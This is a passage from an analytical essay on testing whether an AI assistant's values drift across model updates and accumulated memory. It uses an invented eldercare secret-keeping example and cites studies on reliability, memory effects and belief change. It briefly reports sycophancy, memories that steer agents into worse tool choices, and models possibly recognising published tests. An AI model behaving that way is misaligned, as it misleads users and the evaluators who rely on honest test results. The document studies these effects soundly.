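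The retest figures are also the share of cases where two answers agree, while Lee's are the share where all five do, which is harder to achieve. When five choices split four to one, 6 of the 10 possible pairs still match, and when they split three to two, 4 do. Lee's figures imply that two versions of the same conflict received the same choice in 74% to 83% of cases for the least consistent model and 82% to 88% for the most consistent. These rates still differ from the retest figures, but by much less than a direct comparison of the two sets of percentages suggests.

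Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in 100% of cases and says this confirms that the models have "genuine, measurable preferences". Five choices between two options always produce a majority of at least three, so random answers would also score 100%. Lee tested two of the models on 9 and 10 April 2026 and describes the results as a snapshot that ended on 10 April, so they can't include a retest of those two models weeks later. Lee runs the organisation that owns the test and has not published the scenarios, so outsiders can't check these points.

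To make the design work for comparisons over time, a tester could save the stories the old version wrote and give them to the new version. Otherwise a new model that merely writes different stories may appear to have different values.

### Rewording the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the original conflicts but had another model rewrite them in eleven ways, then collected 129,156 further judgments. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

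The researchers regard the effect of small edits as within the noise, because three identical runs failed to agree in 8.3% of cases. But two runs disagree less often than three, in roughly 5.5% of cases. The models also differed. GPT-4.1's verdicts changed in 7.3% of cases after small edits, nearly double the 3.9% in which its three identical runs disagreed. So even trivial edits seem to have had a modest effect.

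Some rewordings added a hint about who was to blame. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's wish for tea, which he did because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three models blamed him. This could be fickleness or a reasonable response to a man who sounds less willing to listen. The researchers acknowledge that even changes in point of view can alter what a story implies about someone's intentions.

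Libert and colleagues found far larger effects in agents, using three scenarios they wrote themselves. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site must decide whether to stop a chemical leak without its manager's permission. In another, it must decide whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can answer a customer's question about data privacy directly or send a link to the policy. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, keeping all the morally relevant facts and numbers the same, and ran each paraphrase 100 times at each of five levels of seriousness.

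Changing the paraphrase moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 points at one level. It moved the rates of eight of the nine models by more than 50 points on at least one scenario. The standard error for a single paraphrase was at most 5 points, so a tester who used only one paraphrase would have measured the rate for that wording precisely but learned almost nothing about the rate for another.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the author of the yes-no study) compared a questionnaire with concrete choices. In the questionnaire, PVQ-40, respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar they are to each person. For the choices, the researchers wrote 15,000 questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each question offers four possible actions, each expressing a different value. The researchers gave both tests to ten models,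 using five versions of the instructions. Across the five versions, scores varied by 9.3% of their average on the questionnaire and 2.5% on the choices.

Test length may explain part of this difference. A score that averages thousands of questions hides many flipped answers that a 40-item questionnaire would reveal. The result shows that the large test gives steadier totals, but not that a single dilemma question is steadier than a single questionnaire item.

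### Changing the procedure

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes to the procedure on 100 unaltered posts. Normally the model gave its verdict and then explained it. One variation had it explain first, and another moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt. Each change altered about 23% of verdicts. Moving the instructions affected GPT-4.1 most, changing 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

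In a separate part of the study, not included in the 129,156 judgments, the structured procedures agreed only 67.6% of the time across 14,400 evaluations of a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts. The researchers had also balanced the sample so that a quarter of the posts fell under each of the four main verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were by far the most stable. At least one procedure changed the verdict in about 71% of cases. Weighting the results by the mix of verdicts in the full set would lower that share to roughly 58%, which is still a lot of disagreement for changes that added no facts.

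In a third variation, the models received the post with no instructions. More than half of the verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this change may reflect the difficulty of sorting free replies into categories, since two human annotators agreed on the exact category only 66.1% of the time. But they agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the models do seem to blame the narrator less often when they aren't told to judge.

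So if an operator reorganises the system prompt and this moves the tester's instructions, many verdicts could differ from the baseline for that reason alone.

### How steady people are

Huang and colleagues also gave their test to 55 people in the United States and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Five scenarios appeared twice in the same session with the options in a different order, and people chose the same action 69.4% of the time.

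| Study | What the tester repeated | Timing | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, three models | A question, word for word | 3 days to 4 weeks later | 85.6–98.8% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, four models | A post from Reddit | Three runs | 86.6–96.1% (all three agree) |
| Lee, eight models | An instruction to write a dilemma and settle it | 3–4 weeks later, as reported | 91.7–98.6% |
| Huang and colleagues, 47 people | A scenario with its options reordered | Same session | 69.4% |

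People appear much less consistent than models, but the comparison favours the models. Two random choices agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% of the time with two. Corrected for chance, human agreement is about 0.59, where 1 is perfect. People also saw the options in a new order, which affects many models too. Some were probably tired, because the questionnaire had 120 items and the researchers expected it to take two hours. The human figure comes from five repeated questions per person, or at most 235 pairs of answers.

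The human result is a reason not to demand too much consistency from models. Few people would say that someone has no values because they change their mind on three questions out of ten. Moderate retest agreement is therefore compatible with having values, but it means a tester needs many questions to measure them.

### Steady answers and sound measurement

*Validity* is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid, as with Huang's three retested models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest repeatability, at 98.8%, but also the largest yes-no bias of any model in the study. When "yes" was listed first, it almost always answered "no", whether Huang asked if it approved of a course of action or if it opposed it. A tester who asked only about approval would have concluded that the model rejected nearly everything, and a retest would have given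 nearly the same answers.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the least repeatable of the three, showed almost no bias on this measure. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model favoured whichever option affirmed the question, by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The yes-or-no format had hidden this tendency. When Huang reversed the question differently, the estimate fell to 0.13, which is not clearly different from zero. So the measured size of a bias can depend on how the test is worded.

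Like the recognition of tests, such a bias does most harm to a comparison when it changes between the two dates. Suppose the assistant keeps the client's secret 70% of the time, whether the question is "Would you keep it?" or "Would you tell her daughter?". An update makes it more inclined to say "yes" but no less discreet. It now keeps the secret 85% of the time on the first wording and 55% on the second. Writing $k_{\text{yes}}$ for the rate when "yes" means keeping the secret and $k_{\text{no}}$ for the rate when "no" does, the tester can separate the two effects:

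$$\text{stance} = \frac{k_{\text{yes}} + k_{\text{no}}}{2} = 70\%, \qquad \text{pull towards "yes"} = k_{\text{yes}} - k_{\text{no}} = 30 \text{ points}$$

Someone who used only the first question would report a 15-point rise in discretion.

A model can also answer consistently and still choose badly. In the privacy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the customer's question directly almost every time, at every level of sensitivity. Libert and colleagues then added details that made one option clearly better, such as the legal team warning that the internal documents contained errors, or the customer saying they would rather read the policy online. Sonnet often disclosed the information anyway, and across all the clear-cut cases it chose the better option only a little over 70% of the time. GPT-5.4 gave less consistent answers to the ambiguous versions of the same scenario but got every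 clear-cut case right.

A developer could train a model to give steadier verdicts, for example by rewarding it for giving the same answer when a question is reworded. Libert and colleagues suggest such training as a remedy for instability, but they warn that a firm preference is probably the easiest way to score well on their measures. Training for high scores might therefore produce rigid rules with a few explicit exceptions. The researchers did not train any models, so this is untested. Higher retest agreement after an update is not evidence that the new verdicts are better.

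A test can give perfectly repeatable results and still be too insensitive to detect change. In the insider-trading scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made the illegal trade in 27,000 trials with altered wordings. Libert and colleagues note that these models may reject insider trading in general or may only have learned to recognise a published test. Either way, a tester who ran the scenario on two dates would see no illegal trades on either, even if the models had become more willing to break the law in other situations.

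### Stated and enacted values

Questionnaires are short, and psychologists have used them on people for decades, but they record how respondents describe themselves rather than what they choose. Huang and colleagues scored each model on ten basic values twice, once from its PVQ-40 answers and once from its choices in the scenarios. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

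Both correlations are weak, but they are also imprecise because each profile has only ten values. With ten points, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the questionnaire could predict choices fairly well or not at all. People showed much the same gap between stated and enacted values, so it isn't peculiar to AI.

When Huang and colleagues named a value and told four models to pick the action that expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time. Their accuracy was somewhat lower when they had to answer as a person who held that value. But a model can identify the action that expresses a value without tending to choose it.

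In the scenario test, the value profiles of all ten models were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. If the test can't distinguish Grok from Claude, it may not distinguish an assistant from its updated version either. The profiles are averages over thousands of questions, though, so comparing the answers question by question might still reveal differences.

Choosing an action from a list also differs from taking it. Huang and colleagues compared the questionnaire with hypothetical choices, not with work for real users. Libert and colleagues tested models in simulated jobs, giving each model a combined score from 0 to 1 for consistent and sensible behaviour in each scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question. If behaviour in one simulated job is such a poor guide to behaviour in another, a personality questionnaire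 is unlikely to be a good guide to both.

### Instruments that could serve as a baseline

Huang's graded ratings are the strongest candidate of these instruments. The model rates the acceptability of two courses of action in separate conversations, and its stance is the average rating of one minus the average rating of the other. Huang used 24 versions that varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction and the wording. The typical spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ratings can also reveal changes that choices don't. For example, an assistant that still keeps the secret every time may now rate disclosure 4 out of 10 instead of 1.

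Huang also had 21 of the 23 model configurations state a decision in their own words, and two judge models from different companies sorted the replies. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. Across the dilemmas, the median correlation between these decisions and the ratings was 0.87. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had much more trouble with free replies, probably because they gave the models a post without asking for a decision. It therefore seems best to ask for a decision but let the model choose the wording.

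| Instrument | Use as a baseline | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Graded ratings | Detecting shifts too small to change a choice | Several scales and wordings, in both directions |
| Decisions in free text | Avoiding bias towards particular labels | A request for a decision, and one judge for both dates |
| Forced choices | Cheap tests with many questions | Each question reversed, with the options in both orders |
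| Simulated jobs | Behaviour closest to an agent's work | Several paraphrases, each run many times |
| Questionnaires such as PVQ-40 | Comparing stated with enacted values | Repeated runs, several prompts, and a test of choices alongside |

With any instrument, the tester should record the questions, the system prompt, where the instructions appeared, whether the verdict came before or after the explanation, the temperature and the reasoning setting. The tester should also record whether the questions went through the vendor's app or directly to the model.

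The tester should then run the whole baseline twice on day 0. With 100 dilemmas, five wordings and two orders of the options, each run takes 1,000 answers. Comparing the two runs gives the flip rate, and if it is as high as Luna's, the smallest significant change in the average is the 2.4 points calculated earlier. On day 180 the tester uses the same 1,000 prompts. If the average has moved by 10 points because one wording shifted by 50 and the other four did not change, the model has probably changed how it interprets one phrase. A similar shift on all five wordings is better evidence of a change in values.

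If the old version is still available on day 180, the tester should run it too, because a model can change under the same name. Kirgis and colleagues found this with ChatGPT-5, and Huang with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Using more than one instrument also helps to interpret a surprising result. On several dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, Gemini 3 Flash took the opposite side from most other models. On one of them its stance was 0.99, while the average for the other models was −0.67. Huang suspected that the model had misread the scale and checked its raw replies. The model favoured the sacrifice whichever way the scale ran, argued for it in its explanations, and chose it in its free-text decisions. If a shift after an update appears in all of these kinds of reply, it is hard to dismiss as an effect of the question format.

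## Comparing agents that have memory

The retests of questionnaires and dilemmas were run on a model with nothing in its memory. By day 180, the client's assistant has months of notes, including one from her daughter: "Mum hides her falls from us. Please tell me if she has one." If the assistant now keeps the secret 45% of the time instead of 70%, the cause could be an update to its weights, the note, or both. A tester who only repeats the probes on the live assistant can't tell which.

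### What to hold fixed

A comparison isolates one cause only if everything else that affects the answer stays the same. This takes more work for an agent than for a bare model, because an agent also has a *harness*, the program that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and decides what enters its context.

| Component | How it can differ between two tests |
|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor replaces or retrains the model |
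| System prompt | The operator rewrites it, or the harness adds instruction files from a folder |
| Tools | A tool gains an option, or its default setting changes |
| Stored memory | The agent adds, merges or deletes notes |
| Retrieval settings | The software fetches ten notes instead of five, or lays them out differently |
| Conversation so far | One test starts cold and the other follows an hour of talk |
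| Date | A note about "next Friday" goes out of date, and old notes fade |

In *SkillBuffBench*, a planned benchmark of how much written instructions help agents with research tasks, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) also fix the sampling settings, the order of the tasks, and the limits on time, tokens and rounds of work. They compare two models only under the same harness, since a difference between harnesses could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between models. With every result they record hashes of the inputs (short codes that change if a file changes). A tester of drift could do the same for the system prompt and the memory store to detect silent edits.

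Retrieval settings can greatly affect an agent's answers. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. On a set of moral questions, models with a standard memory system were sycophantic in 31.2% of cases. With the same memories placed in the prompt used for chat history, the rate was 20.0%. An operator could cause a shift of that size by changing only the layout of the memories, and a tester might attribute it to the model.

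The date matters because some memory systems forget on a schedule. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe a rule that gives each note a weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{t}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $t$ is the time since the system last retrieved the note, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set the speed and shape of the decay. The system drops notes whose weight falls below a threshold. With invented settings of $\eta = 60$ days, $\kappa = 1$ and a threshold of 0.1, a note that the assistant last used on day 0 disappears after 138 days. If that note recorded the client's wish for privacy, the assistant may become less discreet without anyone having decided anything. Lam and colleagues also warn that repeated summarising can gradually distort what a memory contains, though their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment.

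### Probing a restored copy

A probe can change the assistant it measures. If a tester asks the live assistant whether it would tell the daughter about a fall, the assistant may store the question, its own answer, or a guess that the client has fallen. Its next answer then depends on this one. Under a decay rule like the one above, retrieving a note restarts its decay, so a monthly test could preserve a note that would otherwise have faded.

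In an extreme case, the assistant writes down its first decision and repeats it in all 20 answers. The tester then sees the secret kept in all 20 with a probability of 70%, and in none with a probability of 30%. Two such tests of an unchanged assistant, each starting from the same memory, would give opposite results 42% of the time. In those cases, a permutation test, which assumes exchangeable answers, would indicate an overwhelming change.

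The remedy is to take a snapshot of the agent, restore a separate copy for each question, and discard the copy after it answers. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) did this with 50 agents in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. The agents had different *personas* (character descriptions in their prompts), wrote to one another on simulated social media, and kept their own notes. At eleven checkpoints over 65 hours, the researchers copied each agent's persona, memory and conversation history and ran a set of personality tests on the copies, so the original agents never saw the questions.

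If the copy can still act after its memory is restored, the tester also has to replace its mailbox, calendar and other tools with copies, so that a copy that decides to tell the daughter doesn't send her a real message. The tester also has to keep the copies apart. In the design by Dong and colleagues, each run with memory off gets a new workspace and session, shares no history, cache or memory folder with any other run, and passes nothing on to later runs. If a harness can't turn memory off, the run gets a new, empty memory store.

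Customers mostly can't restore a memory snapshot. Their closest substitute is a temporary ChatGPT chat that draws on the current memory. This keeps the probes from changing that memory, but it doesn't restore the memory from day 0.

### Old or new weights, old or new memory

With snapshots from both dates, the tester can run the old weights with the old memory, the new weights with the new memory, and the two mixed combinations. Suppose that everything else in the table of components stays fixed and that the assistant keeps the client's secret at these rates (all invented):

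| | Memory of day 0 | Memory of day 180, with the daughter's note |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 70% | 60% |
| New weights | 66% | 45% |

Changing only the weights lowers the rate by 4 points, and changing only the memory lowers it by 10. If the two effects simply added up, changing both would lower it by 14. The actual fall is 25. The remaining 11 points are the *interaction*, the part that appears only when both change:

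$$(45 - 66) - (60 - 70) = -11$$

The table also shows that an update can pass a sensible test and still do harm. A developer who tested the new weights with the memory from day 0 would have measured a fall of 4 points, within a tolerance of 5. With the memory the assistant has by day 180, the same update causes a fall of 15 points. The fall caused by the update depends on the memory, so a report should give all four rates.

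Percentages can also suggest an interaction that isn't there, because the same change in a model's scores moves a rate near 50% further than one near 95%. If a note lowers the relative score for keeping the secret by one point under both sets of weights, then at temperature 1 an assistant that starts at 95% falls to 87%, while one that starts at 70% falls to 46%. The falls differ by 16 percentage points even though the note changes the relative score by the same amount. The tester can correct for this by comparing the *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the invented table, the new memory lowers the log-odds by 0.44 with the old weights and by 0.86 with the new ones, so the new weights respond about twice as strongly.

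Measuring an interaction takes many answers because all four rates contribute chance error. With 20 answers in each cell, the standard error of the interaction here would be about 21 points. Detecting an interaction of 11 points with 80% power would take about 600 answers per cell, or 2,400 in all.

A customer who recorded a baseline on day 0, when the assistant's memory was empty, can fill three of the four cells without access to the old weights. The recorded answers fill the top left cell, a new account with an empty memory fills the bottom left, and the client's own account fills the bottom right. These cells give the effect of changing the weights when the memory is empty (4 points) and the effect of adding the memory to the new weights (21 points). The interaction remains unknown because only the vendor can run the old weights with the new memory.

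Even with all four cells, an effect of the weights can show up in the table as an effect of memory, because the model decides what to write into the memory. If the update arrived on day 90, the new version has since chosen which remarks to note, and it may have recorded the daughter's complaints more faithfully than the client's wishes. To separate the two effects, a tester could replay the same recorded conversations to both versions, let each write its own notes, and compare the notes as well as the answers.

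### Evidence that the same context moves models differently

Real models differ in how they respond to the same kind of context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, let text build up in the conversation, and asked the question again, without changing the weights. In one setting, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for several rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by authors with clear political leanings before answering political survey questions. They also tested behaviour, for instance by having the model choose between tools that implied opposite positions.

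| | Stated position changed after debate | Behaviour changed after debate | Stated position changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% |

GPT-5 shifted more often than Claude in debate, and Claude shifted more often after reading. If a vendor swapped one for the other, the change in an assistant's answers would depend on whether its users mostly argue with it or mostly give it documents. Geng and colleagues also tried free debate and five persuasion techniques on both models, to test whether the effect of the technique depended on the model. The effect differed significantly between the models for stated positions but not for behaviour.

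These percentages include answers that would have flipped by chance. For GPT-5 on political questions, chance probably contributed little, because its stated positions changed in only 1.7% of cases after it did its own web research. Its answers to the moral and safety questions may be less steady. The researchers picked safety questions on which one model complied and another refused, and a model may well be close to answering either way on those. They also repeated each question immediately after the debate or the reading, so the results don't show how long a shift lasts or whether it would persist after being summarised into a stored note.

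When the researchers masked the sentences most closely related to a survey question, the shift didn't consistently shrink, so the obvious content was not always the cause. A tester who searches an assistant's memory for notes about secrets may therefore miss the notes that caused a shift.

### Empty and neutral memory

Comparing the old memory with the new one mixes the effect of what the notes contain with the effect of having more text in the context. An *empty memory* shows what the model does with no history. A *neutral memory* has the same length and style as the real one but contains nothing relevant to the probe. For the client's assistant, the tester could replace the daughter's note with one that gives her new address. If the assistant still keeps the secret about 70% of the time with the address note but only 60% of the time with the real note, the content of the real note caused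 the fall.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, shows why the neutral version is needed. Tallam changed an agent's self-description from careful to brisk, let it build up memories, and then restored the original description. A judge model rated how strongly the answers to five tasks showed the brisk style:

| | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original self-description | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Brisk self-description | 7.0 | 7.0 |

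This is a two-by-two design with the self-description in place of the weights. Tallam interprets the results as showing that 68% of the change survived after the original description was restored, since $(5.4 - 2.0)/(7.0 - 2.0) = 0.68$. But the memories came from exchanges in which users had rewarded speed and confidence, so they could have made the agent brisk even if its self-description had never changed. To rule this out, Tallam would have needed an agent that went through the same exchanges with the original description.

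In a follow-up on two other models, the memory consisted of 50 short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks and identical in every condition that had memory. Tallam grants that this pilot can't separate a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of any change in context. The second explanation seems much more likely, since a fixed list of technical trivia can't carry anything over from the edited description. With the original description, adding the trivia cut the average length of GPT-4o mini's answers by almost two thirds, from 1,580 characters to 575.

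Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used both controls in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave eight models 105 invented professional tasks that required choosing a tool's settings. Each model did each task five times with no memory, five times with neutral memories and five times with biased ones. The biased memories described users' private habits. For example, one user likes to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue with a tool that offers a "quick" or a "comprehensive" check. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length, format and detail.

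Agents with neutral memories made a worse choice than they did without memory in 5% to 12% of critical settings, depending on the model. With biased memories, they did so in 38% to 83%. The difference between the two rates for each model, 33 to 78 points, is due to the content of the memories.

These figures are a worst case, because the researchers repeatedly revised each scenario to make the effect as large as possible. They don't claim to know how often it happens in ordinary use. When they gave each scenario the biased memories from a different one, so that notes and task no longer shared telltale words, the excess fell from 43 points to 18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 74 to 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also ran the memories through three common memory systems, which often dropped the personal context when saving, so a taste in novels could become a general preference for speed.

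Memory can also alter the reasons a model gives. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 422 questions, such as workplace dilemmas, whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. The researchers sorted each step of a model's written reasoning into value categories, such as preventing harm or attending to inner experience, and measured how far the sequence moved from the same model's sequence without memory. Meaningless filler in front of the question served as a negative control, and a serious life event such as a bereavement served as a positive control. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, filler raised the distance 11% above the noise floor, which was not significant, and life events raised it 78%.

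Fang and colleagues then added a single fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability. All ten kinds of fact shifted the reasoning of all four models more than filler did, but the final answers often remained plausible. A tester who checks only whether the answers look sensible could miss the shift. A neutral memory would have been a stronger control than filler, which carries no information. Even a trivial fact, such as which car the user drives, might have shifted the reasoning more than filler did.

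There is some evidence that merely having a user's history changes a model's answers. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compares answers without context to answers with synthetic conversations, real users' conversations or stored user profiles as context. Models tended to agree more with the user when they had context from that user, although this varied by model. The user's demographic traits made no significant difference.

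### Testing a single note

An assistant may have hundreds of notes, and the tester may want to know which one changed its answers. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding harmful memories, and its *paired-run* design suits this task. The method restores the agent to its state just before it acts and continues from there twice, once with the original note and once with a neutralised version. Both runs share the model, the sampling settings, the random seed, the state of the tools and everything else in the environment, so any difference that follows comes from the note. Because a single pair can mislead, the method repeats the pairs and takes a majority vote.

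A language model rewrites the note, taking out the suspect instruction and leaving the harmless facts. Deleting the daughter's note entirely would also remove the fact that the client has a daughter, and that alone might change the assistant's answer.

Each note needs its own extra runs, so testing 300 notes with 20 pairs each takes 6,000 runs with a neutralised note, plus the runs with the original memory. The tester may also wrongly conclude that neither of two notes matters if the daughter made the same request in both, because neutralising one leaves the other in force. Neutralising related notes together avoids this.

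### Testing the model or the agent

Testing an agent with its memory intact measures the agent that the client actually deals with, while resetting the memory first measures the model. Which test is more relevant to whether values have changed depends partly on who is asking.

A developer has good reasons to reset an agent's memory before testing it. One model may serve thousands of clients, each with a different memory, and a change in the weights affects all of them. With an empty memory, the test is the same every time and repeated answers are exchangeable, which is why Dong and colleagues base their main results on runs with memory off. Resetting also helps separate the vendor's responsibility for the weights it trained from the daughter's responsibility for the note she wrote.

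The client has equally good reason to want the memory kept, because after the first day she never uses the assistant with an empty memory. In the invented table, a reset test would show a fall of 4 points and miss most of the change that affects her.

The underlying question is whether a memory belongs to the system or to its situation. It could count as either in the function that Voudouris and colleagues use for a disposition. If the daughter's note is part of the situation, the assistant has the same values in new circumstances, but if the note is part of the system, the system has changed and its values may have too.

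A value shows across many situations, so the tester can run probes unrelated to the note to see how far its influence spreads. If the note changes only what the assistant tells this daughter about falls, it works like a piece of information or an instruction about one matter. If the assistant also shares the client's bank details and letters to a friend more freely, its memory is having the same effect as a change in values. The skimmed novels that led to hasty catalogue checks are an example of this wider influence.

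An experiment by Alisch and colleagues suggests that memory can strongly shape an agent's character as well as record events. They added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to their simulated world, then swapped memories between it and ordinary agents. Across 20 pairs, an agent with swapped memory moved about 60% of the way towards the other agent on 105 personality measures. Swapping the persona prompts instead had an only slightly smaller effect. When the researchers exchanged two agents' memories and conversation histories and restarted the world, each behaved like the other from its next turn. All the pairs involved the same authoritarian agent, in one world and on one model, so the 60% may not hold elsewhere.

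A tester who can run only one comparison should therefore choose it based on the claim they want to test. If the claim is that an update left the model's values unchanged, they should compare the versions with memory reset, adding a few realistic memories to catch interactions like the one in the table. They should use the assistant's own memory to test whether this client's assistant still has the values it had on day 0.

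### Copies with different histories

Agents that start out identical can become different. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024), ten agents with no initial personality or memories shared one Llama 2 model and exchanged messages as they moved around a grid. Their memories and measured personalities diverged. Alisch and colleagues ran their own world ten times from the same starting point. Each time, nearly all the agents were in contact early on, and contact then narrowed to a few lasting pairs. Some of the same pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance would predict, but the agents' histories still differed from run to run.

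Suppose two clients received the same assistant on day 0. One has the daughter who left the note, and the other has no relatives who ask about her. After the same update, the first client's assistant keeps a secret about a fall 45% of the time, and the second's does so 66% of the time. A test that keeps memory shows this 21-point gap, but a test that resets memory can't distinguish the assistants because they run on the same weights and prompt. Both results are correct, and it would be misleading to call either rate "the assistant's" without naming the client. *Position* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in telling an agent from the model, or one agent from another, when several agents run on one model. Recording the snapshot with each result at least identifies which agent the tester measured.

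Testing many copies also helps the tester find the cause of a change. If all the copies' answers change after an update, the new weights are the likely cause, because the copies' memories have little in common. If only one copy's answers change, the tester should look in its memory.

An operator with thousands of clients can't test every copy, but can restore a random sample and measure how far the copies have spread. Chance has to come out of that figure first. If 50 copies each answer 20 times and every one of them truly keeps the secret 70% of the time, their measured rates will still vary with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Suppose the measured standard deviation is 18. Since the variances add, the true spread is about

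$$\sqrt{18^2 - 10^2} \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

If the true rates follow a roughly normal distribution around 70%, about one client in six has an assistant that keeps such a secret less than 55% of the time, which the average alone would not show. The lowest measured rates are partly due to chance, so the operator should question those copies again, from the same snapshots, before going through their clients' notes.

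## Changed behaviour with unchanged values

In her note, the daughter makes a request and also mentions that her mother hides her falls. An assistant that reads this may infer that the mother has had other falls and is more likely to fall again than it had thought. It could then start telling the daughter about falls while caring about privacy and safety exactly as much as it did on day 0. A tester who compared verdicts would correctly report that the assistant's behaviour had changed, but might also wrongly report that its values had.

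The problem extends beyond memory. A system's choices depend on its values, beliefs, abilities and available options, so a change in any of these can change what it chooses.

### Beliefs and desires together

This point did much to discredit behaviourism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the most influential of the technical objections to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach, who both published versions of it in 1957. Wanting to stay dry tends to make someone carry an umbrella only if she believes it might rain, and that belief tends to do so only if she wants to stay dry. Neither state has a typical behaviour of its own, so nobody can define either by behaviour without mentioning the other.

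In *Perceiving*, Chisholm also considers a proposal to define what a word means to a speaker by the objects the speaker is willing to apply it to. Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog and says yes when someone asks "Hund?". Under the proposal, his word for dogs would then apply to the fox. The definition works only if it mentions what Karl *believes* the animal to be. If he sees the fox again in better light and says no, his answer has changed, but the word means the same to him as before.

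Behaviourists can reply that they never meant to define mental states one at a time. As the Encyclopedia notes, they can ascribe beliefs and desires to a person as a group, but they then have to give up a separate definition for each. Similarly, an assistant's verdicts can support or undermine a combination of values and beliefs, but they can't support a claim about its values unless the tester assumes something about its beliefs.

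### The same weights and a new estimate of risk

Suppose the assistant gives a weight of $w_P = 2$ to the client's privacy, which it would lose by telling the daughter, and a weight of $w_S = 20$ to preventing another serious fall. It also believes that telling the daughter would halve the risk of such a fall, which it estimates at $p$. Keeping the secret is the better choice if

$$w_P > w_S \cdot \frac{p}{2}$$

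With these weights, keeping quiet is the better choice as long as $p$ is below 20%. On day 0 the assistant estimates the risk at 11.5%, so telling would gain 1.15 in safety and lose 2 in privacy, and the assistant should keep quiet. By day 180 its estimate is 22%, so telling would gain 2.2 and still lose 2, and the assistant should tell.

An assistant that answers at random won't always take the better option. If the gap between the two sides works like a difference in scores at temperature 1, the probability that it keeps the secret is

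$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_P - w_S\,p/2)}}$$

This gives 70% on day 0 and 45% on day 180, the rates from the running example. But two quite different changes give the same result:

| What changed since day 0 | Weight on privacy | Weight on safety | Estimated risk | Keeps the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 20 | 11.5% | 70% |
| The estimate of risk | 2 | 20 | 22% | 45% |
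| The weight on safety | 2 | 38 | 11.5% | 45% |
| The weight on privacy | 0.95 | 20 | 11.5% | 45% |

The formula uses the safety weight and the estimated risk only as a product, so nearly doubling either one has the same effect. However many times a tester repeated this probe, they could not work out which of the two had changed.

### Understanding the probe

An update can change a verdict simply because the new version reads better, as with the line about blood thinners deep in the medical note. Suppose that the assistant tells the daughter 80% of the time when it notices the line and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it notices the line in a share $c$ of its answers, it tells her at a rate of

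$$0.8\,c + 0.2\,(1 - c)$$

The rate is 30% when $c$ is one in six and 55% when $c$ is seven in twelve. Better reading alone can therefore produce the whole fall from 70% to 45% in how often the assistant keeps the secret.

Similar scores on a general test of ability wouldn't rule this out, because averages can stay close while results on single questions change a lot. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports this pattern on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the only change is switching on a model's reasoning mode.

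### New beliefs

A model can acquire new beliefs from its context, as with the daughter's note, or from training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They drew on a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy that people's reactions come from a few core beliefs about themselves. For each of six such beliefs, including "incapable" and its opposite "capable", they fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The events were the same for all six beliefs, and the reactions almost never named the belief.

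The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each of its 96 items describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. On the kinds of question the training hadn't covered, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief an average of 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

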